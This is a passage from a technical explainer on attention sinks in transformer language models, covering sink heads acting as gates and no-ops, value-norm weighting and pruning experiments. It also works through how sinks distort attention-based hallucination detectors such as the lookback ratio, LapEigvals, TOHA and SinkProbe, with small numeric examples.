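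They also measured how much BERT's loss $\mathcal L$ would change with each attention weight. From layer 5 on, where attention to the separator becomes heavy, the gradient for that attention is very small. This supports the no-op reading, but it shows less than it may seem to. For a head with output $o=\sum_j A_jv_j$, the gradient for a single weight is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial A_j}=\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial o}\cdot v_j,$$

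so a small value vector is enough to make it small. The calculation changes one weight and holds the others fixed. In a running model, any weight that leaves the separator goes to other tokens, whose value vectors are larger. The amount of attention on the separator can therefore matter a good deal even if its content doesn't.

In *Quantizable Transformers*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) describe a BERT head that, on some texts, put almost all its attention weight on separators, full stops and commas. The value vectors of these tokens were small, so the head's output was close to zero. On other texts, the head was only a partial no-op. It still put much of its weight on these tokens, but it put some on ordinary words, which supplied most of the update.

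Bondarenko and colleagues also proposed that this behaviour causes BERT's activation outliers. A weight near zero requires a large gap between scores, and because the softmax never reaches zero, training keeps widening the gap. They tested this by training BERT with a modified softmax that can output exact zeros. The largest activation fell from about 735 to 20, and perplexity improved slightly, from 4.49 to 4.41.

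A head can be inactive on one kind of text and active on another. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, describe head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B (counting from zero), which attends to the first token on Wikipedia prose and elsewhere on computer code from GitHub. When they set the head's output to zero, the model became much worse at predicting code, but its performance on Wikipedia hardly changed. This intervention is better evidence than an attention map because it tests whether the model uses the head. They call this head dormant on prose and active on code, and report that many others also depend on context, though usually in ways that are harder to describe.

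Guo and colleagues also explain why the sink's value vector becomes small. They trained a one-layer model on artificial text in which each character usually depends only on the one before it. After any of three trigger characters, though, the next character is a copy of the one before the trigger. The feed-forward block learned the ordinary transitions and the head learned the copying. At ordinary characters the head had nothing useful to add, so training moved its attention to the first token. A large value vector at that token would then have disturbed the prediction, so training shrank the vector, which in turn made attention to the first token less disruptive.

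They found a similar pattern in the training of OLMo-7B, an open model with published intermediate versions. In layer 24, attention to the sink tokens rose rapidly to over 90%, and their value vectors shrank between training steps 10,000 and 100,000. The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B also fits this pattern. Barbero and colleagues found that its value vector is smallest for the opening token, which the head attends to when inactive, and largest for the apostrophe.

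### The sink weight as a gate

Write $a$ for the weight on the sink and separate the sink from the rest of the head's output:

$$o=a\,v_{\text{sink}}+\sum_{j\neq\text{sink}}A_jv_j
=a\,v_{\text{sink}}+(1-a)\sum_{j\neq\text{sink}}\tilde A_jv_j,\qquad \tilde A_j=\frac{A_j}{1-a}.$$

The rescaled weights $\tilde A_j$ sum to 1. They are the weights that the softmax would give the other tokens if the sink were absent. If the sink's value vector is near zero, the first term drops out:

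$$o\approx(1-a)\sum_{j\neq\text{sink}}\tilde A_jv_j.$$

When a head gives weight $a$ to a first token whose value vector is close to zero, its output is approximately a weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors, multiplied by $1-a$. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, call this factor an implicit gate because it works like the explicit gates in some newer models. They found that the first token's value vector is close to zero in several models, and that setting it to exactly zero barely reduces performance.

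Deleting the sink, as in the chatbot test, sets $1-a$ to 1, so heads that should be nearly silent contribute at full strength.

Suppose a head puts 0.90 of its attention on the sink, 0.09 on "capital" and 0.01 on "Australia". In another text it puts 0.90 on the sink, 0.01 on "capital" and 0.09 on "Australia". The gate, which is one minus the sink weight, is 0.10 both times, but the head copies mostly "capital" in the first text and mostly "Australia" in the second. The sink weight measures how far the head is switched on, not which content it used. In the "Canberra" example, the head with 90% of its attention on the first token was running at a tenth of its possible strength. Whether that is unusual depends on what the same head does on other texts.

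The gate can also be written as a sigmoid, $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. With $z_j$ for the scaled score of token $j$,

$$1-a=\sigma\Big(\log\sum_{j\neq\text{sink}}e^{z_j}-z_{\text{sink}}\Big).$$

The gate opens when the combined scores of the other tokens exceed the sink's score. Guo and colleagues tried 128 different final tokens in OLMo and found that the sink's score varied much less than the other tokens' scores. If that holds generally, the gate changes mostly because the other tokens' scores change.

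### Weighting attention by the value vectors

The gate formula assumes a single sink with a negligible value vector. A more general correction is to multiply every attention weight by the length of the vector that the head copies. Take a sink and two ordinary tokens:

| Token | Attention weight | Value norm | Contribution norm | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 22.0% |
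| First ordinary token | 0.06 | 2 | 0.12 | 58.5% |
| Second ordinary token | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 | 19.5% |

The sink receives 90% of the attention but accounts for only 22% of the summed contribution norms. The largest contribution comes from a token that receives 6% of the attention.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues introduced this measure in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020). They write a head's contribution to the residual stream as $\sum_j A_j f(x_j)$, where $f(x_j)$ is the value vector multiplied by the head's part of $W_O$, and they use $\lVert A_jf(x_j)\rVert$ in place of $A_j$. Including $W_O$ matters because it can stretch some value vectors and shrink others.

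On 992 Wikipedia extracts, BERT's heads gave large weights to separators, commas and full stops, but these tokens contributed little to the heads' output. For separators, the rank correlation between attention weight and the length of $f(x)$ was −0.69, so heads that attended more to a separator tended to copy less from it. For ordinary tokens, the correlation was −0.06.

The correction also affects ordinary words. Kobayashi and colleagues found that BERT gives common words shorter vectors. A word's frequency rank correlated with vector length at 0.75, but with attention weight at only 0.06. A monitor that adds up attention over a passage will therefore tend to overstate the contribution of words like "the", even if it excludes the sink.

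However, a norm measures only a vector's length, not its direction. If two tokens each contribute a vector of length 0.12 and the vectors point in opposite directions, their norms sum to 0.24 but the output is zero. In the table, the two ordinary tokens together could add a vector of any length between 0.08 and 0.16. A long contribution may also lie in a direction that later layers don't use. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of research on BERT, says that most of the heads that do the "heavy lifting" may remain uninterpretable even after the norm correction.

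### Different attention maps, same output

Cancellation also means that very different attention maps can send the same output to the rest of the model. Suppose a head has one-dimensional value vectors, and three tokens have the values 0, 1 and −1. The head outputs zero with weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, where the first token is a strong sink. It also outputs zero with weights of 0.02, 0.49 and 0.49, where there is almost no sink.

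Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that this kind of ambiguity is unavoidable when a text is longer than the head dimension. Take a text of 1,000 tokens and a head dimension of 128. The last token's attention is a row $A_t$ of 1,000 weights, and the head's output is $A_tV$, where $V$ has 1,000 rows and 128 columns. A change $\delta$ to the weights leaves the output unmoved if

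$$\delta V=0.$$

This is a set of 128 equations in 1,000 unknowns, so at least $1000-128=872$ independent directions satisfy it. The weights must also sum to 1, which adds an equation and leaves at least 871.

The weights must also stay non-negative. This rules out none of the directions, because the softmax makes every weight positive and a small enough step keeps it positive. But it can make the permitted steps very short. If a sink has 90% of the attention, the other 999 tokens average about 0.0001 each, so a step that lowers any of these weights soon brings it to zero.

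In BERT, every token can attend to the whole text. Llama and other text generators have a causal mask, so each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Token number $t$ therefore has only $t$ weights, and at least $t-129$ free directions once $t$ exceeds 129. The proof doesn't guarantee any for the first 129 tokens. Over the 1,000-token map, this adds up to at least 379,756 free directions among about 500,000 weights.

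Brunner and colleagues remove this ambiguity by subtracting the part of the attention that cannot affect the output. They call the remainder effective attention. A token whose value vector is zero gets zero effective attention. In BERT's middle layers, the peak at the separator disappears, which is consistent with the no-op reading. Effective attention can be negative, so the weights can't be read as shares. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes an alternative whose weights still form a probability distribution.

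The count of free directions includes many maps that the head could never produce. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) criticises Brunner and colleagues for considering only how a head uses its weights and not how it computes them, and argues that the dimension of the key vectors matters too. With the keys and values fixed, one token's weights depend only on its query. The query and the output each have 128 numbers, so a small change in the query will usually change the output. The proof therefore doesn't show that a real head moves freely among hundreds of equivalent maps, but it does show that two different attention maps can produce the same output.

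A similar dispute took place in 2019 over simpler text classifiers. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued that attention is not explanation, partly because very different attention weights could give almost the same prediction. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied that these alternative weights are weak evidence unless a trained model would produce them, and that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what one expects of an explanation.

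### Removing the sink heads

If a high sink weight means that a head does nothing, deleting the heads with the highest sink weights should do little harm. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*. They measured each head's attention to the first token on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, just as the model began its answer. Removing a single head with a high sink weight made almost no difference to MMLU accuracy, while removing some of the heads with low sink weights did.

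They then removed many high-scoring heads at once by setting each head's part of $W_O$ to zero, leaving the first and last layers unchanged. The pruning ratio is apparently a share of the whole model, since pruning Gemma-3-4B by entire attention blocks at 12.5% removes 23 of its 34 blocks. The table gives average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems that a model solves in writing.

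| Model | Eight multiple-choice tests | GSM8K, ratio 12.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 64.8% → 64.1% (ratio 12.5%) | 39.2% → 26.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.9% → 64.3% (ratio 12.5%) | 86.1% → 31.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 71.6% → 69.4% (ratio 25%) | 71.5% → 66.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3% → 63.1% (ratio 25%) | 49.1% → 44.5% |

The multiple-choice results fit the no-op account well at the lower pruning ratio. Wanda-SP, which prunes heads based on their weights and activations, reduced Gemma-3-4B's average to 59.4%. The drop in accuracy is clearer at the higher ratio, where Llama-3.1-8B fell from 65.3% to 52.4% even on MMLU, which Sok and colleagues used to choose the heads.

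On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B lost nearly two-thirds of its accuracy. The most likely explanation is that some heads that are dormant at the start of a multiple-choice answer become active in the middle of a calculation, like the Llama 2 head that is dormant on prose and active on code. Small errors may also accumulate over a long solution. Either way, a high average sink weight is poor evidence that a head is useless. A head whose gate opens fully for one token in a hundred has an average gate value of about 0.01, but the answer may depend on that token.

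### Sinks that carry information

A head that attends mostly to a sink does almost nothing only if the sink adds little to the tokens that attend to it. Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, describe sinks that add more. In a head in layer 3 of Phi-3 Medium, a Microsoft model, they found two sinks in the same text. Tokens that attended to the same sink received a common change to their vectors, and the two groups were still distinguishable in layer 17. They call this mechanism "catch, tag, release", in which a sink attracts a group of tokens, the head adds the same mark to each, and later layers can use the mark to tell the groups apart.

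They show how this could work with a small example. The model reads a list of numbers with a separator somewhere in it and must average the numbers after the separator. Each number $x_i$ has the vector $(x_i,-1)$ and the separator has $(0,-s)$, with $s$ very large. In the first layer, the score between two numbers is $x_ix_k+1$ and the score between a later number and the separator is $s$, so every number after the separator gives it nearly all its attention. The separator's value vector is $(0,s)$. Adding it gives

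$$(x_i,-1)+(0,s)=(x_i,\,s-1).$$

Numbers before the separator can't attend to it, so they never receive the large second coordinate. The second layer attends only to tokens that have this coordinate and averages their first coordinates, which gives the right answer.

Here the sink weight is close to 1, so the gate formula would classify the first-layer head as off, although the task depends on that head. The formula fails because the separator's value vector is large. Norm-weighted attention would avoid this mistake by giving the separator a large contribution.

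The evidence that language models rely on this mechanism is weaker. Zhang and colleagues write that tasks like averaging "necessitate" it, but their theorem shows only that it is sufficient. Their observations of Phi-3 Medium come mainly from visualizations of individual prompts. They also compressed the model by half with three methods, and the version that best preserved the sinks improved most when the prompt included worked examples. But the methods differ in other ways, so the sinks may not explain the larger improvement.

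Zhang and colleagues think that first-token sinks may still switch heads off, and that sinks later in the text do the tagging. The causal mask makes this division plausible, because an opening marker that is always the same carries no information about the text after it, while a later sink can attend to the text before it. A monitor that treats every sink as empty is therefore less likely to be wrong about the opening marker than about a full stop in the middle of a document.

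The opening marker can carry information if someone alters the model's attention. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *BOS Summary* that the marker's vector is normally almost identical for every input in two vision-language models. They then let the marker attend to the entire prompt in a single layer while the model processed the prompt. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the altered vector could be matched to its own prompt among 500 in up to 97% of cases. The summary appears only after this intervention, so the result does not show that ordinary first-token sinks store summaries.

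The intervention also reduced the marker's share of attention, by 52 percentage points in Qwen3-VL-8B but by only 2 in Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model. Llama's average score on four reading and reasoning benchmarks still rose from 56.2 with ordinary step-by-step prompting to 60.9. Its sink weights were almost the same as before, although the sink now had access to the whole prompt.

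## How sink tokens enter the scores computed from attention maps

Most attention-based detectors reduce each head's map to one number or a short list. A sink affects all of these numbers, but not all in the same direction. The simplest way to compare them is to strengthen the sink and see how each one changes. If only the sink's score before the softmax rises, the other weights shrink in proportion to the gate $1-a_t$, where $a_t$ is the weight that token $t$ gives to the first token, but the other tokens' shares of the remaining attention, $\tilde A_{t,j}=A_{t,j}/(1-a_t)$, stay the same. A score meant to show which part of the text the model used should then ideally not change.

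### The log-determinant

Because of the causal mask, every entry above the diagonal of an attention map is zero. A map of four tokens with a strong sink might look like this:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0.80&0.20&0&0\\0.80&0.15&0.05&0\\0.80&0.02&0.15&0.03\end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are the solutions of $\det(A-\lambda I)=0$. The top row of $A-\lambda I$ has a single non-zero entry, so the determinant is that entry times the determinant of what remains after deleting the first row and column. The remaining matrix is triangular too, and repeating the step gives

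$$(1-\lambda)(0.20-\lambda)(0.05-\lambda)(0.03-\lambda)=0.$$

The eigenvalues are therefore the diagonal entries, which are the weights that the tokens give to themselves. The determinant of $A$ is their product.

Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Check*, use this shortcut to compute what they call the Attention Score. For one head and a text of $m$ tokens, prompt and response together, it is

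$$\frac1m\log\det A=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log A_{j,j},$$

and they combine the heads of a layer into one number. They expected a model's internal state to differ between true and invented statements, and they chose eigenvalues because these should capture how tokens interact. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) gives a plainer interpretation, "self-focus". On this reading, high self-attention suggests that the model is building coherently on its previous step, and a weak diagonal may indicate hallucination.

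The triangular shape leaves little room for interaction between tokens. If the fourth token above moved its 0.15 from the third token to the second, the determinant would be the same. The sink does affect it, however. The first token's entry is always 1, so its logarithm is zero. Every other term splits in two:

$$\frac1m\log\det A=\frac1m\sum_{j=2}^{m}\big[\log(1-a_j)+\log\tilde A_{j,j}\big]$$

The four-token map has a score of −2.03. Raising the sink's weight to 0.90 in every row lowers the score to −2.55, which looks more like hallucination under the self-focus reading.

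The logarithm also gives the most influence to the least active heads. Suppose one head in a layer of 32 is almost dormant, and its sink weight rises from 0.990 to 0.999 at every token. The layer's average score falls by about 0.07. The sink weight of a more active head would have to rise from 0.50 to 0.95 to lower the average by the same amount.

### Laplacian eigenvalues

Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, treat the map as a network in which tokens are nodes and attention weights are links. They compute its Laplacian, a matrix that mathematicians use to find bottlenecks in networks, because they suspected that hallucinations come from a disturbed flow of information. Their version is

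$$L=D-A,$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix that holds, for each token, the average attention it receives. Their detector, LapEigvals, keeps the largest few eigenvalues of $L$ for each head and trains a classifier on them.

Since $D$ is diagonal and $A$ is triangular, $L$ is triangular as well, and its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries $D_{i,i}-A_{i,i}$. To get the average in $D$, the 2025 paper divides the sum of column $i$ by the number of non-zero entries in the column. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so a text of $T$ tokens has $T-i+1$ of them, one for token $i$ itself and one for each later token:

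$$D_{i,i}=\frac{1}{T-i+1}\sum_{u=i}^{T}A_{u,i}=s_i$$

This is exactly the sink score of Gu and colleagues, so

$$\lambda_i=s_i-A_{i,i}.$$

Binkowski and colleagues pointed out in the SinkProbe paper (2026) that each Laplacian eigenvalue equals a token's sink score minus its self-attention. But the paper computes the sink score by dividing the total attention a token receives by $T-i$, which is one too few and means dividing $A_{T,T}$ by zero at the last token. With the correct count, $T-i+1$, the last token's sink score equals its self-attention, so its eigenvalue is always zero.

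The error in the printed formula barely changes the sink score of a token near the start of a long text, but it doubles the score of the second-to-last token. A program that used the formula as printed would inflate the scores of the final tokens, which make up most of a short answer.

For the four-token map, the correct formula gives:

| Token | Self-attention | Sink score | Laplacian eigenvalue |
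|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.850 | −0.150 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.123 | −0.077 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.100 | +0.050 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.030 | 0 |

The first token has the highest sink score and the lowest eigenvalue. Its self-attention is always 1, so

$$\lambda_1=s_1-1=-\frac1T\sum_{t=2}^{T}(1-a_t),$$

which is never positive. Apart from the factor $1/T$ in place of $1/(T-1)$, it is minus the average of the implicit gate. SinkProbe keeps the largest sink scores, and the top one typically belongs to the opening token. LapEigvals keeps the largest eigenvalues and will often leave that token out, unless it keeps nearly as many eigenvalues as the text has tokens. The two detectors can therefore select different tokens, even though an exact formula connects their features.

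If the sink has the same weight $a$ in every later row, increasing $a$ multiplies all the eigenvalues by the same factor. Raising $a$ from 0.80 to 0.90 halves each one, so −0.150 becomes −0.075 and 0.050 becomes 0.025. The first token's sink score rises to 0.925, and the other tokens' sink scores halve.

The formula also weakens the argument about bottlenecks. An eigenvalue depends on the total attention a token receives, but not on which later tokens that attention comes from, so two maps that route information quite differently can have identical eigenvalues. LapEigvals is therefore unlikely to be detecting bottlenecks in the usual sense.

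### The lookback ratio

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, look for answers that a document in the prompt does not support. They expected a model to attend less to the document, and more to its own words, when it invents something. Suppose the prompt has $N$ tokens and the model has so far produced $M$ response tokens. For one head, with $\alpha_j$ for the current attention weight on token $j$, they compare two averages:

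$$A(\text{prompt})=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\alpha_j,\qquad A(\text{response})=\frac1M\sum_{j=N+1}^{N+M}\alpha_j$$

$$\text{LR}=\frac{A(\text{prompt})}{A(\text{prompt})+A(\text{response})}$$

They average this ratio over a stretch of text and train a linear classifier on the values from all heads.

If a prompt has ten tokens and the response has five, a head might give 0.80 of its attention to the first token, a total of 0.10 to the other nine prompt tokens, and 0.10 to the response. The prompt average is $0.90/10=0.09$ and the response average is $0.10/5=0.02$, so the lookback ratio is $0.09/0.11=0.82$, which looks like an answer closely supported by the prompt. Without the first token, the prompt average is $0.10/9=0.011$ and the ratio is 0.36.

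If the sink's weight drops to 0.60 and the remaining 0.40 is again split equally, the other prompt tokens get 0.20 and the response gets 0.20. The average weight per token is then 0.08 for the prompt and 0.04 for the response, so the ratio falls to 0.67. The ratio computed without the first token stays at 0.36. A monitor using the first ratio would register a shift away from the prompt, although the head still divides its attention among ordinary tokens in the same way.

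In general, let $p$ be the share of the non-sink attention that goes to the prompt. Then

$$\frac{\text{LR}}{1-\text{LR}}=\frac MN\cdot\frac{a+(1-a)p}{(1-a)(1-p)}.$$

As the sink's weight $a$ approaches 1, the ratio also approaches 1, so a head that does almost nothing appears to rely completely on the prompt. This makes hallucination seem less likely, even though the same stronger sink moves the log-determinant in the direction that suggests hallucination. Excluding the first token from the ratio cancels the factor $1-a$ and removes the sink's effect.

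The SinkProbe paper prints the lookback ratio with the response average in the numerator, which gives $1-\text{LR}$, or 0.18 in the first example. A linear classifier can compensate by reversing the sign of each weight and adjusting its offset. Readers need to check which version a paper uses, because a high value means more attention to the prompt in the original version and more attention to the response in the SinkProbe version. Bar-Shalom and colleagues use the original version, in which low values in certain heads accompany hallucination.

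The printed formula also divides by the length of the whole response, whereas Chuang and colleagues divide by the number of tokens generated so far. If the five response tokens in the example were the start of a 50-token answer, dividing by 50 instead of 5 would reduce the response average from 0.02 to 0.002 and raise LR from 0.82 to 0.98.

The original formula also divides by zero just before the model produces its first response token, when $M=0$. Bar-Shalom and colleagues set the response average to zero in that case, which makes the ratio 1 for every head and every text. For a one-word answer, this constant can make up a large part of the feature.

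### Topological divergence

TOHA, a detector by Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, measures how loosely a response is connected to its prompt. It sets the distance between two tokens to 1 minus the attention weight between them, so strong attention means a short distance. Distances within the prompt are zero, which makes the prompt a single point. TOHA then finds the minimum spanning forest, the shortest set of links that connects every response token to the prompt, either directly or through other response tokens. Its score for a head is

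$$d=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\text{forest}}(1-A_{i,j}),$$

where $|R|$ is the number of response tokens. The final score averages up to ten heads, which TOHA chooses with a small set of labelled examples. Bazarova and colleagues interpret a long forest as a sign that the response contains something new relative to the prompt. When the prompt should supply all the facts, new content is suspicious.

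A strong sink simplifies the forest completely. Suppose every response token gives more than half of its attention to the first token. The link to the first token is then shorter than 0.5. Any link between two response tokens is longer than 0.5, because less than half of the attention is left for it. The shortest forest therefore connects each response token directly to the first token, and

$$d=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t\in R}(1-a_t).$$

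The score is then one minus the average sink weight over the response. An average sink weight of 0.80 gives a score of 0.20, and one of 0.60 gives 0.40, regardless of how the head divides the rest of its attention. As with the lookback ratio, a stronger sink makes the response look better supported.

This seems to conflict with what Bazarova and colleagues saw in the heads that TOHA selects. In those heads, hallucinated responses often attend strongly to the first token and supported responses do so less, yet the hallucinated responses score higher. Many of these heads copy text from earlier in the input, and copying heads are known to attend to the first token when there is nothing to copy.

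Both observations can be true if heads attend less strongly to the first token as a fallback than to the names they copy. A head might give a copied name an attention weight of 0.95, a link of length 0.05, but give the first token only 0.60 when it finds no match, a link of length 0.40. If the fallback weight were also 0.95, the two responses would get the same score, because TOHA measures the strength of the best link regardless of whether it leads to the right name or the first token.

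### Divergence from uniform attention

van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, measures how far a head is from spreading its attention evenly. The feature is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For a row with $t$ weights, it is

$$D=\sum_{j=1}^{t}A_{t,j}\log\frac{A_{t,j}}{1/t}=\log t-H(A_t),$$

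where $H(A_t)=-\sum_jA_{t,j}\log A_{t,j}$ is the entropy of the weights. Evenly spread attention has a divergence of zero, and attention to a single token has a divergence of $\log t$. Van Dijk averages the divergence over the answer for each head and trains a classifier on the averages.

The intuition is that a model with reliable knowledge concentrates its attention on informative tokens, while an uncertain model's attention is less focused. Van Dijk also suggests that a confidently wrong model may concentrate on misleading tokens, so whether high or low concentration counts as a warning has to be learned from the training data.

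Neither idea allows for a head that concentrates on an uninformative token because it has nothing to do. The entropy splits into a part for the choice between the sink and everything else and a part for the choice among the other tokens:

$$D=\log t-h(a)-(1-a)H(\tilde A_t),\qquad h(a)=-a\log a-(1-a)\log(1-a)$$

Once the sink has more than an ordinary token's share of attention, raising its weight increases the divergence. In the 15-token example, with attention spread evenly within the prompt and within the response, $D$ is 1.69 at a sink weight of 0.80 and 1.00 at 0.60. Without the first token, $D$ is 0.04 in both cases, so nearly all of the apparent concentration comes from the sink.

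### Exact relations and coupling

The Laplacian formula holds for every causal map, but the other features are less directly related to the sink score. Binkowski and colleagues acknowledge that sink scores and lookback ratios have no algebraic relation. A sink score averages a column of the map, while a lookback ratio compares parts of a row. They influence each other only because every row sums to 1.

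The log-determinant can be computed exactly from the individual sink weights and the remaining shares, but not from the sink score. For example, two heads can both have an average sink weight of 0.50 if one gives the sink 0.50 at every token and the other alternates between 0.01 and 0.99. Their sink scores are practically equal, but the average of $\log(1-a)$, where $a$ is the sink weight, is −0.69 for the steady head and −2.31 for the alternating one, so their log-determinants can differ widely.

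The fact that attention weights sum to 1 doesn't guarantee the direction of change either. The calculations so far kept the other tokens' shares fixed, as if only the sink's own score changed. But the final-token test by Guo and colleagues suggests that the sink's weight probably falls mostly because another token has become a better match.

Suppose the head in the lookback example shifts 0.20 of its attention from the first token to a relevant name in the prompt. The sink's weight drops from 0.80 to 0.60, as before, but the lookback ratio stays at 0.82 because both tokens are in the prompt. If the ratio excluded the first token, it would rise from 0.36 to 0.63, which better reflects the shift in attention.

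The other two features change misleadingly. If all five response tokens behave like this, TOHA's score for the head rises from 0.20 to 0.40, which counts as evidence of hallucination. The divergence from uniform attention falls from 1.69 to 1.28, which makes the head look less focused. A detector trained on many heads may learn to correct for this, but whether the model found the name can't be determined from any single head's score.

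### Text length

All these features include some correction for length, but they all still depend on it. Sriramanan and colleagues divide the log-determinant by the number of tokens. This stops the score from growing in magnitude just because there are more terms, but each term still falls as attention spreads over more tokens. If every token spreads its attention evenly, the score is −3.64 for 100 tokens and −5.91 for 1,000. As written, the formula also averages over the prompt. With 900 prompt tokens and 100 response tokens, nine-tenths of the terms are fixed before the model starts to answer.

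Binkowski and colleagues average the attention in each column for the same reason. Even with this averaging, the scores depend on text length. If attention is spread evenly, the first token's sink score drops from 0.052 in a text of 100 tokens to 0.0075 in one of 1,000, and its Laplacian eigenvalue drops from −0.95 to −0.99. The averages for the last few tokens are also unstable, since each includes only a few rows.

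The lookback ratio is correctly 0.5 at any length when attention is spread evenly. Sinks and heads that attend to nearby words distort it, because the weight on a sink or on the previous word doesn't grow with the number of tokens around it. Suppose the prompt has 1,000 tokens and a head always gives 0.80 to the first token, 0.10 to the rest of the prompt and 0.10 to the previous word of the response. Its lookback ratio is 0.04 after five response tokens and 0.82 after 500. If the first token is left out, the ratio still climbs from 0.005 to 0.33.

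TOHA divides its score by the length of the response. *CodeTD* (2026), which applies a similar method to computer code, divides its features by the sizes of the prompt and response token sets. Neither correction removes the effect of length on the attention weights. If the gap between a sink's pre-softmax score and the other tokens' scores stays fixed, a sink that gets 90% of a head's attention in a text of 100 tokens gets 47% in one of 1,000. As long as the sink gets more than half of the head's attention, TOHA's score rises just because the text gets longer.

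Van Dijk's feature includes length explicitly, as $\log t$. If a head puts 0.80 of its attention on the sink and spreads the rest evenly, $D$ is 3.19 for 100 tokens and 5.03 for 1,000. The exact count is uncertain because the appendix mentions $t-1$ positions in one sentence and $t+1$ in the next, but this makes little difference in a text of a few hundred tokens.

Length matters most when it is related to the label. Van Dijk tested this on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, with Llama-3.2-3B. Answer length alone identified correct answers with an AUROC of 0.36, which means longer answers were wrong more often. He describes such results as close to chance or weakly reversed, but a classifier can reverse the signal and identify wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.64. Part of a detector's success could therefore come from length, and testing length separately doesn't show how much.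 A fairer test would compare right and wrong answers of equal length, or measure how much the attention features add to a classifier that already uses length.

### Chat templates and delimiters

Chat software wraps a user's question in a template, with special markers for the beginning and end of each turn, labels for the speakers and often a standing instruction. These tokens increase the prompt length $N$ in the lookback ratio whether or not the model attends to them. If a template adds ten tokens to the original example and they receive almost no attention, the average attention per prompt token falls from 0.09 to 0.045 and the ratio from 0.82 to 0.69. Two models with different templates can therefore have different ratios even when their heads attend to the question in the same way.

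Template tokens also become sinks. Binkowski and colleagues listed the most frequent top-ranked sinks for three models on two datasets and found mostly special tokens, spaces, punctuation and simple markers of the answer format, with few meaningful words. In Llama-3.2-3B, the strongest sink was almost always in the prompt, and the second usually was too. From the third on, sinks were increasingly likely to be in the answer, especially in worked solutions to school math problems.

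A feature that separates the prompt from the response depends heavily on which side of the boundary a sink is on. Suppose the five response tokens in the lookback example include a line break, and 0.30 of the attention moves from the first token to the line break. The first token now has 0.50, the other nine prompt tokens 0.10 in total, the line break 0.30, and the other four response tokens 0.10 in total. The lookback ratio drops from 0.82 to 0.43, and the model seems to be relying on its own words. But if the line break's value vector is as small as the first token's, the head's output has barely changed.

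Removing only the first token makes this worse, because the line break then dominates the comparison and the ratio falls to 0.12. Removing both sinks gives a ratio of 0.31. A monitor that makes this correction therefore has to find the sinks in each text and check their value vectors, since a delimiter in the middle of a document can carry information.

Delimiters affect both the log-determinant and the Laplacian through the attention they give themselves. A full stop that attends mostly to itself has a large diagonal entry, which raises the log-determinant, but the attention it draws from later tokens tends to lower those tokens' diagonal entries. The Laplacian eigenvalue is the average attention a token receives minus the attention it gives itself, so a token with a high sink score can have a low eigenvalue. For example, a full stop in a long text that gives itself 0.60 and receives an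 average of 0.20 has a high sink score but an eigenvalue of about −0.40. A word that receives the same 0.20 but gives itself only 0.02 has an eigenvalue of about 0.18, so LapEigvals would rank it far above the full stop.

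## What hallucination detectors learn from attention sinks

SinkProbe, a detector built only from sink scores, usually picks out wrong answers slightly better than the other attention-based methods do. Sink scores therefore contain some information about which answers are wrong. The source of that information is less clear, because wrong answers also tend to be longer and to come from harder questions.

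### SinkProbe's results

Binkowski and colleagues tested SinkProbe on four open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters and on seven datasets. Five contain factual questions. The other two, GSM8K and UMWP, contain math problems, and UMWP is built around problems that have no answer. Each model answered every question once. GPT-4.1 then compared the answers with reference answers and labelled the wrong ones as hallucinations, except on GSM8K, where a program checked the answers. Any wrong answer counts as a hallucination in these tests, including an arithmetic error.

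For each of the 28 model-dataset pairs, they trained and tested a separate logistic regression on the answers using five-fold cross-validation. The table gives some of the AUROCs, with standard deviations across the five folds.

| Model and dataset | SinkProbe | Best other attention method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, UMWP | 0.879 ± 0.009 | 0.838 ± 0.017 (lookback ratio) | +0.041 |
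| Llama 3.2 3B, TruthfulQA | 0.785 ± 0.059 | 0.771 ± 0.048 (log-determinant) | +0.014 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B, TriviaQA | 0.878 ± 0.008 | 0.866 ± 0.009 (lookback ratio) | +0.012 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GSM8K | 0.845 ± 0.017 | 0.835 ± 0.017 (lookback ratio) | +0.010 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, NQ-Open | 0.758 ± 0.016 | 0.754 ± 0.012 (topological divergence) | +0.004 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B, GSM8K | 0.811 ± 0.036 | 0.841 ± 0.063 (lookback ratio) | −0.030 |
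| Llama 3.2 3B, UMWP | 0.757 ± 0.017 | 0.809 ± 0.017 (log-determinant) | −0.052 |

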